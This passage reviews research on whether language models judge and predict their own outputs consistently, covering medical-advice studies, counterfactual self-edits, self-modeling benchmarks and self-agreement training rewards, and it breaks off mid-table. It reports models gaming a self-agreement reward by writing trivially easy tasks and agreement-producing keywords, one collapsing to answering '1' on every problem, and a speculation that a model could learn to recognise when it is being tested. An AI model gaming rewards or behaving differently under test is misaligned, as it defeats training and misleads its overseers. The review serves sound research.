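The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, so going from chance-level to perfect consistency multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by e^1.116, or about 3. Few pairs differ by that much. A more typical difference is 0.21, the standard deviation of the consistency scores, which multiplies the odds by about 1.26. A model that repeats 70% of the mistakes, roughly the average for these nine models, would then repeat about 75%.

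Models with higher benchmark accuracy made fewer mistakes, as one would expect (β₁ = −1.732). Mancoridis and Hitzig call the two results together a "consistency dilemma" because developers want consistent models for systems that review their own work, but the more consistent models made more clinical mistakes.

This doesn't contradict the arithmetic result from Li and colleagues, because they compared answers from the same model and found that the consistent ones were more often right, while Mancoridis and Hitzig compare whole models after allowing for benchmark accuracy. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models explain a topic, write multiple-choice questions from the explanation, and later answer them without seeing the explanation. Their scores correlated only moderately with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark (r = 0.361). The model's own answers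 served as the key, so a mistake that it repeated counted as correct.

### Nine models and one influential test

The 440 pairs are not independent, since each model supplies about 49 of them. If GPT-4o tends to be both consistent and mistake-prone, that appears in the data about 49 times. Adjusting only for similarity between pairs with the same concept gives β₂ a standard error of 0.224 and makes the result look overwhelming (p < 0.000001). Adjusting for similarity within models as well raises the standard error to 0.533 and p to 0.036. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.07 to 2.16, so the true link could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. Even this interval may be too narrow, because such standard errors tend to be too small when there are only nine groups.

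A further analysis compared each model only with itself. If consistency went with mistakes within a model, GPT-5, for example, should repeat more mistakes about the concepts on which it is most consistent. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so the analysis found no sign of this pattern. Noise could hide a real effect, since each pair's consistency score seems to rest on a single trial of each test. But as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge, the link they report is a difference between nine models. Those models also differ in many other ways.

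The choice of models and mistakes may also have affected the result. Proniakin and colleagues kept mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeated, and suggest that this may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided only 20% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored high on many of the consistency tests, so the selection may have strengthened the link between consistency and repeated mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro, which is missing from the comparison, was also highly consistent but avoided 32% of the mistakes, slightly more than average, so including it would probably have weakened the link. Mistral Large doesn't fit the pattern, since it repeated the most mistakes even though its consistency was below average on most of the yes-or-no tests.

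The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations, one of the twelve. When the researchers left it out, the coefficient dropped from 1.116 to 0.617 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). Leaving out any one of the others gave a coefficient between 0.93 and 1.30, although in three of those cases p also rose slightly above 0.05.

In this test, the model must give a correct answer but omit a key step from the explanation, then label the explanation complete or incomplete. Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel with the clinical mistakes, many of which are omissions. For example, a patient whose seizures had increased from monthly to once or twice a week needed to reach a neurologist or an emergency department the same day. The model identified the danger but advised contacting the neurologist "today or tomorrow".

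The parallel is weaker than it seems because the scoring rule counts a model as consistent when it reports that its explanation is incomplete, although the researchers describe the test as showing whether a model will "endorse" an underspecified answer. GPT-5.1 recommended hospital admission for a man with lung disease and a fever, then judged its reasoning incomplete, and was marked consistent. GPT-5 diagnosed a girl's knee condition, judged its reasoning complete, and was marked inconsistent. The models that more often reported gaps in their own explanations therefore tended to leave gaps in their medical advice, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the test measures attention to missing steps.

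A model can also fail this test by writing the wrong kind of explanation, even if it then judges that explanation correctly. GPT-5's explanation of the knee condition mentioned the patient's age, the injury, the symptoms and where the knee was tender. It may have been complete, despite the instruction, in which case GPT-5 judged it correctly. A model that tends to include important steps even when told to leave them out would look inconsistent, and would also be likely to omit fewer warnings for patients. This could produce the link between consistency and mistakes even if consistency itself had no effect on mistakes.

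### Consistent concepts or a habit of saying "yes"

Mancoridis and Hitzig favour the reading that a consistent model applies a concept in the same way when it writes and when it judges. Such a model will approve its own mistakes if its version of the concept is wrong, as with self-consistent errors about facts. This is a danger for systems that check their own work, but the medical study doesn't test it directly, because the models answered each patient once and didn't review their answers.

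Some models may instead score high because they tend to say "yes". A model that said "yes" 90% of the time without reading the text would have an adjusted score of (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80 on all ten yes-or-no tests, above the average for most of them. The same habit might cause medical mistakes. A patient with heart disease and a tight chest asked whether the cause was "really anxiety", and the model largely agreed when it should first have told the patient to seek urgent care. An agreeable model could thus be consistent without a stable grasp of any concept, and also be unsafe. Mancoridis and Hitzig list this tendency among their limitations and say that separating it from consistency needs more work.

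Five of the ten questions ask whether the text is good, and five ask whether it is flawed. A model that approved of everything would score 1 on the questions about whether the text is good and −1 on the others, for an average of 0. A habit of approving therefore can't produce a high score on its own, but a habit of saying "yes" to whatever the question suggests can.

An earlier study offers some evidence for this alternative. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, had nine models write five true and five false examples of each of 32 concepts, including rhyme schemes, game theory and psychological biases. The models then judged whether each example was a true one. The question was the same for true and false examples, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong half the time. The researchers doubled the share of mismatches to get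 an "incoherence" score, on which 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. This score equals 1 − J, where J is the measure used to show the yes-bias on birthdays.

GPT-4o's incoherence was 0.64, the worst of the nine, meaning it misjudged 32% of its own examples. In the 2026 tests, where "yes" was always the consistent answer, it was close to perfect on several tests of examples and attributes and scored 1.00 at recognising its deliberately wrong explanations. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so the question format may not explain the whole difference. But the results are what one would expect from a model that tends to answer "yes".

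A tendency to say "yes" can't fully explain the results. No model said "yes" regardless of the text, since the rates varied widely between tests. GPT-5 recognised all its lists that contained a false attribute but only 47% of its wrong explanations. The models also differed on the two multiple-choice tests, where a tendency to agree gives little advantage. Leaving out either of those tests lowered the coefficient slightly, which suggests both contributed to the link with mistakes.

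The researchers could run a simple check on the existing data by calculating self-consistency from the two multiple-choice tests alone and seeing whether higher self-consistency is still associated with more clinical mistakes. A better check would need new trials in which the model answers each question about both kinds of text. For instance, the tester would ask "Is this an invalid example?" about valid examples as well as invalid ones. A model that merely agrees would then fail half the trials, as in the 2025 study.

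## Predicting which edits change one's own answer

A consistency test doesn't measure whether a model can predict when its answers will differ. Suppose a model counts 6 prepositions in a paragraph and 4 after the tester moves a sentence. If it had predicted that the move would change its count, it would be inconsistent but right about its own behaviour. Another model might give the same count both times after wrongly predicting a change. Predicting these changes is a different kind of self-knowledge, since it concerns what the model does rather than what its text contains.

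To score these predictions, the tester runs the model on both versions, records whether its answer changed, and compares the prediction with the record. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) calls this record the behavioural ground truth. Scoring doesn't require an answer key, because the record can be accurate even if both of the model's answers are wrong.

### Edits that the model proposes

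One way to test such knowledge is to ask the model for an edit that would change its own answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what change would make it predict a low risk, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual. To test it, the doctor enters the new blood pressure in a fresh run and checks whether the prediction changes.

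The example comes from Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They wanted edits to be valid, meaning that they flip the answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would flip it. Minimality is hard to check in ordinary text because nobody can try every possible edit, so they built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible people. The other two covered house prices (1,600 cases) and heart disease (1,936).

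The researchers first collected the model's prediction for every case, which gave them a complete map of where its answers change. They then asked it to revise each case so that its answer would flip, and looked up the revised case on the map. They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance:

d = (1/p) × Σ |change in feature k| / (range of feature k)

Here p is the number of features, and Σ sums over them. The two most different cases in the set are a distance of 1 apart. The excess distance is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest edit that would have worked.

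Suppose a model predicts a low income for someone with a high school diploma, and adding eight years to the person's age would be enough to flip its answer. Ages span 79 years, so that edit has a size of ½ × 8/79 ≈ 0.05. The model instead adds eight years and a master's degree, which is six steps up a scale with a range of 23. This edit has a size of ½ × (8/79 + 6/23) ≈ 0.18, so the excess distance is 0.13.

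### Edits that work and edits that are small

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the reasoning model o3, with two kinds of request. One asked for an edit that would flip the answer. The other asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to measure its size. The table gives averages over the seven models. The excess distances include only edits that flipped the answer.

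| Task | Edits that worked, any size | Excess distance | Edits that worked, smallest requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make edits of any size, nearly all the edits worked, but many were extreme. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the set 46% of the time. That house had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Anyone would expect a model to call it expensive, so these successes are little evidence that o3 knows where its own answers change. When the models had to make the smallest edit that would work, most of their edits were too small to change the answer. They found the smallest possible edit in 14.9% of cases on average, compared with 2.9% when edits could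 be any size.

A model that is unsure where its answers change has to trade off keeping an edit small against making it work, because larger edits are more likely to work. But if its guesses were too high as often as too low, and it aimed exactly where it expected the change, about half of its edits should work. The averages of 20% to 36% suggest that most models also underestimated how large an edit they needed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception on the income task, where 67% of its small edits worked.

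Neither unpredictably unstable answers nor an inability to work out distances accounts for the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed did so with every wording. When asked, o3 always picked the closest of four houses, but most of its small edits still failed.

Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before proposing an edit. The model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. When they told it to imagine receiving each revised case in a new conversation, the share of edits that worked rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

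### Why the test needs a fresh run

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much the result changes if the original exchange stays in the conversation. In one example, they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans are added, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. In a fresh run it answered 26, not 25, so the edit failed. The right answer to the revised problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22, and a starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made it 25.

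The table shows how often the model's answer to its revised maths problem matched the target.

| Model | Fresh run | Original exchange visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 6% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3% | 54% |

When the exchange is visible, the model can read the target and repeat it without solving the problem. Tan and colleagues saw the same jump when they left the requested word count in the conversation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues treat the difference as a flaw in the models' reasoning, but copying alone could produce it.

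Keeping the exchange visible doesn't always help. On film reviews, the DeepSeek model's success rate fell from 92% in a fresh run to 54% with the exchange visible. It may have repeated its original label, which was also in the conversation. Keeping the exchange can therefore make the score misleadingly high or low.

The low scores in fresh runs also need careful interpretation. In the maths task, a model has to write a problem with a chosen answer and then solve it. Failure at either step looks like poor self-prediction, even if the model can predict its own behaviour well.

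### Larger models on ordinary text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer benefit from model size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews, or pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other. Larger models' edits changed their own answers far more often (the correlation with size was 0.87), and each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The edits generally stayed close to the original text.

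Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The different tasks may explain this. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would alter almost any reader's verdict, so a model can succeed by knowing what the words mean. Predicting the exact square footage at which its own answer changes requires knowledge more specific to that model. Kalyvas and colleagues also did not know the smallest edits that would work, so an edit close to the original text could still have been larger than necessary. A tester could try each model's edits on a different model. If they changed its answers just as often, they would be evidence of skill with language rather than self-knowledge.

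One prompt asked the model to identify the words behind its answer and then change only those. This produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the evidence human annotators had marked, but fewer of the edits changed the model's answer. An explanation that looks better to a person can therefore be less useful for predicting what the model will do.

### When the tester supplies the edit

Zeng and colleagues included a version in which the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester supplies the edit and the model predicts whether its answer will change. This removes the difficulty of inventing a suitable edit. One of their examples works as follows:

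1. The model receives a problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. What do they weigh together? The answer is 125 + 498 = 623.
2. The tester adds a note to the problem: "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb." The model answers the edited problem ten times.
3. In a separate run, the model sees both versions and predicts whether its final answer would differ.
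4. The tester compares this prediction with the most common answer to the edited problem.

| Model | Runs that changed to 622 | Behavioural ground truth | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 10 | Change | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | Change | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | No change | No change |

All three models gave the same reason for their prediction, that they would rely on the stated relationship between the weights and not on the note, but only Claude Opus 4.7 usually did. Its correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the same reasoning led the other two models to the wrong prediction. Its prediction also did not account for the three runs in which the note changed its answer.

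The scoring doesn't depend on whether 622 is a mistake. GPT-5.5 and Gemini detected the conflict and usually treated the recorded weight as overriding the calculation. That reading is defensible, but they had wrongly predicted that they wouldn't adopt it.

Models can also overestimate how much an addition to the prompt affects their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 received a jigsaw puzzle problem with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It ignored the instruction in all five runs and gave the correct answer, 1 hour. When asked which part of the prompt most affected its answer, it named this instruction. Removing the instruction changed none of its answers, but removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five.

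### The skill score

A model whose answers rarely change can seem to predict itself well. If edits flip its answer 5% of the time, it scores 0.95 by always predicting "no change", without being able to say which edits matter. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual example:

skill = score − baseline

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the baseline is the score from always giving the most common right answer. For questions that ask for a probability, it is the score from always giving the average. In the example above, the baseline is 0.95, so a model that always says "no change" has a skill of 0. A model that scores 0.90 has a skill of −0.05 and would score higher by always saying "no change".

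The subtraction also limits how high skill can go. A model that predicted perfectly would have a skill of only 0.05 if 5% of its answers changed, but 0.50 if half of them did. A very consistent model therefore scores low however well it predicts itself. Youden's J, the measure applied earlier to the birthday task, would be 1 in both cases.

### Results for 18 models

The full benchmark's main comparison uses nine tasks based on questions about maths, code, safety and social bias. Besides predicting whether an edit changes its answer, a model estimates the probability of a change, picks the most influential of three edits, and predicts how often its code will contain a certain feature. It also writes out its predicted answer and proposes edits that would change it.

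DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 1, but no model could reach that. The baseline is at least 0.5 for the yes-or-no task, a third for the two multiple-choice tasks and 0.75 for the four probability tasks, which use squared error. The two writing tasks have a baseline of zero. Even perfect predictions would therefore give an average skill of at most (0.5 + 2 × 0.67 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1)/9, or about 0.54, which is still well above DeepSeek-V3.1's result.

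The two writing tasks also account for much of the average. Qwen3-8B's average skill was 0.108. It scored 0.489 on predicting its full output and 0.572 on proposing edits, but averaged −0.013 over the other seven tasks. A model can easily pass the output task without self-knowledge by ignoring the request for a prediction and answering the prompt. Binder and colleagues had avoided this shortcut by asking about a property of the output, such as its second character.

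Chance may have lowered some scores. In the 18-model comparison, the researchers ran each prompt only once, and some commercial reasoning models can't run at temperature zero. A random change in an answer would then look like an effect of the edit. The researchers checked this on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that running each prompt more often made little difference.

### What training improved

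Zeng and colleagues then rewarded models for accurate predictions. They took questions from about 100 datasets and had another model propose edits. They recorded how the model in training responded to the original and edited questions. Each prediction earned up to 1 point for accuracy and 0.5 for following the required format. The table shows skill before and after training on all the tasks together.

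| Model | Average skill, before | After | Skill at predicting a change, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.107 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.068 | −0.089 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.082 | −0.027 |

Training raised all three models' benchmark averages, but none ended with positive skill at predicting whether an edit would change its answer. Always predicting the more common outcome would have worked at least as well. Training on this task alone didn't help much either, giving skills of −0.021, −0.087 and 0.013.

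Part of the improvement came from formatting. A reply that the scoring software can't read counts as a failure, and before training some models ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. Suppose training raises the share of readable replies from 80% to 100% and the average score of those replies from 0.70 to 0.75. The overall score then rises from 0.56 to 0.75, mostly because more replies are readable. The researchers separated the two effects and attributed 38% of GPT-OSS-20B's gain in raw score, 45% of Llama's and 88% of Qwen's to better predictions, though Qwen's overall gain was the smallest.

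The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama only to estimate the probability of a change, rewarding its predictions raised its average skill to 0.070. Having it imitate worked examples lowered the average to −0.069, because the model often produced gibberish on the other tasks.

### Does self-prediction need privileged access?

A model could predict its own behaviour from general knowledge, for instance that language models tend to trust an official-looking note. To test whether models use more than this, Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions of the same behaviour. They also repeated the comparison with the models' roles swapped.

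| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself best. The formula suggested earlier for the advantage of having written a text also works here, because it cancels differences in the models' general ability. It gives an advantage of ½ × (48.5 + 49.4 − 36.6 − 31.8), or about 15 percentage points.

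Llama's advantage in predicting itself disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so both models had learned something about when Llama changes its answer.

Zeng and colleagues got mixed results from a similar comparison, using models trained to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. In one pair, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. This alone doesn't rule out privileged access, since Qwen was much better at the benchmark even before training. In a second pair, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.129 on its own behaviour, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-20B had a skill of 0.125 on its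 own behaviour, compared with 0.085 for Qwen3-8B.

By the same formula, the advantage in this pair is about 0.05. But the two self-prediction scores equal the models' averages over all nine tasks, so they probably include the task of predicting one's full output. A model has an obvious advantage on that task because it can answer the prompt as usual. The result may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model has special insight into which edits change its answers.

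Zeng and colleagues concluded that the gains from training do not consistently amount to introspection, and they use "self-modeling" for accurate prediction from any source. A model that shows no advantage may still have privileged access that it doesn't use.

Running an edited prompt is more reliable than asking the model to predict the result, so predictions would be more useful when there are too many possible edits to try. Zeng and colleagues tested one such use by giving models' reports about their own weaknesses to an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The reports sometimes helped, but the effects were small, and the researchers did not claim a clear benefit.

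## Using self-agreement as a training reward

Zeng and colleagues rewarded models for predicting their own answers, checking each prediction against a record of what the model did. A simpler method needs no such record. The model judges the same thing several times, and the reward is higher when its verdicts agree. Consistency then becomes a training target as well as a measurement.

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) used a self-agreement reward to teach models to recognize which tasks they can do. They call this ability self-knowledge. Their meaning is closer to that of Kadavath and colleagues than to a model's understanding of its own text, although the model does write the tasks it judges.

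### The KnowRL loop

The researchers began with 100 example tasks from the model, 50 that it said it could do and 50 that it said it couldn't. Graduate students checked its solutions to the first group, and the researchers checked its reasons for the second. Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The model sees three examples and invents tasks that it is confident it can do. Repeating this 10 to 15 times gives about 50 to 60 tasks.
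2. Filters remove unsuitable tasks.
3. The model judges each remaining task eight times, calling it "feasible" or "infeasible".
4. Each task x earns the reward r(x) = (verdicts that match the majority) / 8, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.
5. The model repeats the process with tasks that it believes it can't do.

If six of the eight verdicts are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. Tasks with high agreement can become examples in later rounds.

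The formula doesn't measure whether the verdicts fit the instruction. If the model tries to invent a feasible task and then calls it infeasible eight times, it still earns the full reward. A model that calls every task feasible earns it too.

A model can also increase its reward by writing tasks that are easy to judge, without getting better at judging. Kale and Dhami noticed this during training, when the models began to write overly simple or overly complex tasks and to use keywords that produced agreement. They responded with filters that remove near-duplicates, awkwardly worded tasks, and tasks with phrases such as "generating images", which a text-only model obviously can't do.

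The paper's appendix lists a temperature of 0 for the eight verdicts, which is puzzling because verdicts generated at that temperature should nearly always be identical. Almost every task would then earn a reward of 1, so the reward would barely distinguish between tasks.

### The feasibility-boundary test

To measure progress, Kale and Dhami used a test from Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*. It is a generate-then-verify test in which the property is whether the model can do the task. Each of five models wrote tasks that it considered feasible or infeasible, giving one of 11 reasons for each infeasible task, such as missing context or malicious intent. In a separate run, the model received 400 tasks of each kind and either attempted each one or rejected it with a reason. The test has three main measures:

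- *Accuracy* is the share of all tasks on which the model agreed with itself. It had to attempt the feasible tasks and reject the infeasible ones for the original reason.
- *Foresight* is the share of tasks written as infeasible that the model rejected for the original reason.
- *Insight* is the share of all rejected tasks that the model had written as infeasible and rejected for the original reason.

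The table gives the averages over two styles of prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Foresight | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

"Accuracy" here means self-agreement, since nobody checked whether the models could do the tasks. The highest score with either prompt was 0.80, from which Kale and Nadadur conclude that models misjudge their capabilities at least 20% of the time. (The abstract's figure of "more than 80%" appears to be a mistake.)

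Even 20% overstates the disagreement about feasibility. With the more elaborate prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.80 for accuracy, 0.81 for foresight and 0.68 for insight. These scores imply roughly the following counts:

| How GPT-4o wrote the task | Attempted | Rejected for the original reason | Rejected for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 316 | – | 84 |
| Infeasible | 8 | 324 | 68 |

GPT-4o reversed its view of feasibility on about 92 of the 800 tasks, or 12%. On another 68, it changed only its reason. The two reasons it confused most often were "incoherent context" and "illogical or ill-formed", and a task could easily fit both.

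Kale and Nadadur also measured which way the models erred. Their "confidence balance" takes the share of supposedly feasible tasks that a model rejected, subtracts the share of supposedly infeasible tasks that it attempted, and divides the result by the larger share. On tasks that tested the limits of a model's skill, the overall score was 0.90, close to the maximum of 1, which they interpret as overconfidence when writing tasks. The division can exaggerate small differences, since shares of 2% and 0% give a score of 1.

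### What KnowRL improved

Kale and Dhami trained two models for 30 rounds. They then tested the models on new tasks the models had generated and on 1,000 questions from SelfAware, which Yin and colleagues built to test whether models recognise unanswerable questions. Half of these questions were unanswerable.

| Model | Accuracy on own tasks, before | After | F1 on SelfAware, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
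| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The paper reports gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, the largest gains are 9.4 for accuracy and 7.0 for F1. Most of the improvement came early, and progress had nearly stopped by the last five rounds.

The gains on the models' own tasks may reflect only greater agreement. Each version of a model wrote its own test, so a model that learned to write clearer tasks during training would score higher even if it got no better at judging them. After training, both models still scored below 50%, which is the score a model would get by attempting every task if half were meant to be feasible.

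SelfAware is better evidence because its questions are fixed and its answer key comes from outside the model. Easier self-written tasks can't explain a gain there. But F1 can rise when a model merely becomes more inclined to call questions unanswerable. If a model does so at random for a share q of these questions, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is q, which gives

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

F1 is 56% at q = 0.64 and 63% at q = 0.86, so Llama's entire gain could come from a greater tendency to call questions unanswerable. Calling every question unanswerable would give 66.7%, which is higher than Llama's final score and only slightly lower than Qwen's. The results show that training changed how the models respond to outside questions, but Youden's J, or separate precision and recall, would be needed to show that they got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

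### Small changes to a task the model said it could do

A model may be confident about a task only because it has seen similar ones. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tested this by having four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine and confirm that they could do them. There were 34 tasks per model and field. The researchers then made three altered versions of each task. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with others from the same field, Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. The model that wrote the task then had to attempt each altered version or declare it infeasible.

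The MIRAGE score is the average share of altered versions that the model calls infeasible. The SKEW score is the average share of pairs that receive different verdicts, out of the six pairs formed by the original and its three altered versions. Higher scores are worse on both.

| Model | MIRAGE | MIRAGE, science | MIRAGE, medicine | SKEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
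| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Some of the SKEW scores can't be right. Claude's overall score of 0.32 is lower than its scores in all four fields (0.36 to 0.48), which is impossible for an average over equally large fields. The overall MIRAGE scores do match the averages of their fields.

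Kale and Nadadur attribute the reversals to memorisation, but they applied the three changes together, so the cause might instead be the translation or an awkward substitution by Gemini. They also don't report how often the models rejected unaltered tasks at this stage. In *Line of Duty*, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the unaltered tasks it had written as feasible. Those tasks were meant to be close to its limits, so the rate here might be lower.

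Some altered tasks may also have become harder or stopped making sense, in which case rejecting them was reasonable. The first version of Kale's *Mirage of Mastery* reports that the researchers spot-checked 10% of the samples. The 2026 version adds that experts checked all the altered tasks and removed those that had become harder. The scores and the number of tasks are the same in both versions.

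### The case for optimising consistency

Despite such problems, Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some failures appear only when answers are compared. For example, if one user suggests that the flavouring MSG is harmful and another suggests that it is safe, a model may agree with both, and each reply can look acceptable on its own.

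Pres and colleagues propose a general consistency function, φ (phi), that scores a set of inputs and outputs together. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with outputs y₁ and y₂, one form is

φ = 1[ R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂) ] − 1

R is a relation between the inputs, S is the relation that the outputs should have if R holds, and the arrow means "if … then". In the preposition test, R holds if x₂ is x₁ with its first sentence moved to the end, and S holds if the two counts are equal. φ is 0 if the model is consistent and −1 if it isn't. With other choices of R and S, the same function covers negation, flattery of the user and a model's descriptions of its own behaviour.

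One way to train with this function is to maximise

L + λ × (average φ)

L is an ordinary training objective, such as imitating good answers or staying close to the original model, and λ sets the weight of consistency. A model that gives every input the same answer has the highest possible φ in the preposition test, so only L can penalize it. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend training for helpfulness at the same time, or limiting how far the model can drift from the original.

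Pres and colleagues also address the possible objection that their method only moves the difficulty to choosing φ. They reply that recognising whether two answers are consistent is usually easier than writing a good answer. To the objection that hand-designed structure has often become obsolete as models grew, they respond that their method constrains outputs and leaves the architecture alone. They concede that consistency could make a model too rigid where context matters, and leave it to experiments to determine how serious this problem is.

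Pres and colleagues' most speculative concern is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which a model with bad aims might use to recognise when it is being tested. They still expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee, because such models could report their own behaviour more reliably. This depends on training producing honest reports, and they acknowledge that consistent explanations don't guarantee honesty.

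### Accuracy rises, then collapses

The risk that a model learns to give one answer for every input has appeared in practice. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without using the correct answers. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured accuracy on separate competition problems.

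Rewarding self-agreement worked well at first. With all three training sets, the model's best accuracy was about double its original accuracy, and with two of them it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the self-assigned reward jumped. Training on correct answers, by contrast, kept improving the model. After 1,200 steps of training on self-agreement, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and the number 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8), it wrote "espionage" and then 1. It earned nearly the full reward because all of its solutions agreed.

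Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed on an easier set of problems after more than two passes through it.

### Why rewarding wrong answers can help at first

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, the self-agreement reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. This explains how a model becomes confident in a wrong answer, but not why its accuracy on new problems rises first.

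Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for why wrong majority answers can do little harm. Each training step combines updates from many problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own update. If wrong majority answers push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while effects that many problems share add up.

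The researchers tested this by corrupting correct rewards. They compared the resulting update with the one from correct rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13. How the errors are distributed therefore matters more than how many there are. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones in all five models tested.

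Rewarding correct answers still improved the model more over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues measured the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers to each problem in a standard maths test. After 20 training steps, this accuracy had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with rewards for correct answers. The runs were too short to show whether a collapse like the one on DAPO would occur.

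This explanation suggests a particular risk for KnowRL. A general tendency to answer "feasible" affects many tasks in the same way, so the errors it causes would tend to reinforce one another. Kale and Dhami saw no collapse in 30 rounds, but they did not report how often the trained models gave each verdict.

### Safeguards against collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three safeguards on DAPO:

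| Safeguard | Needs correct answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|
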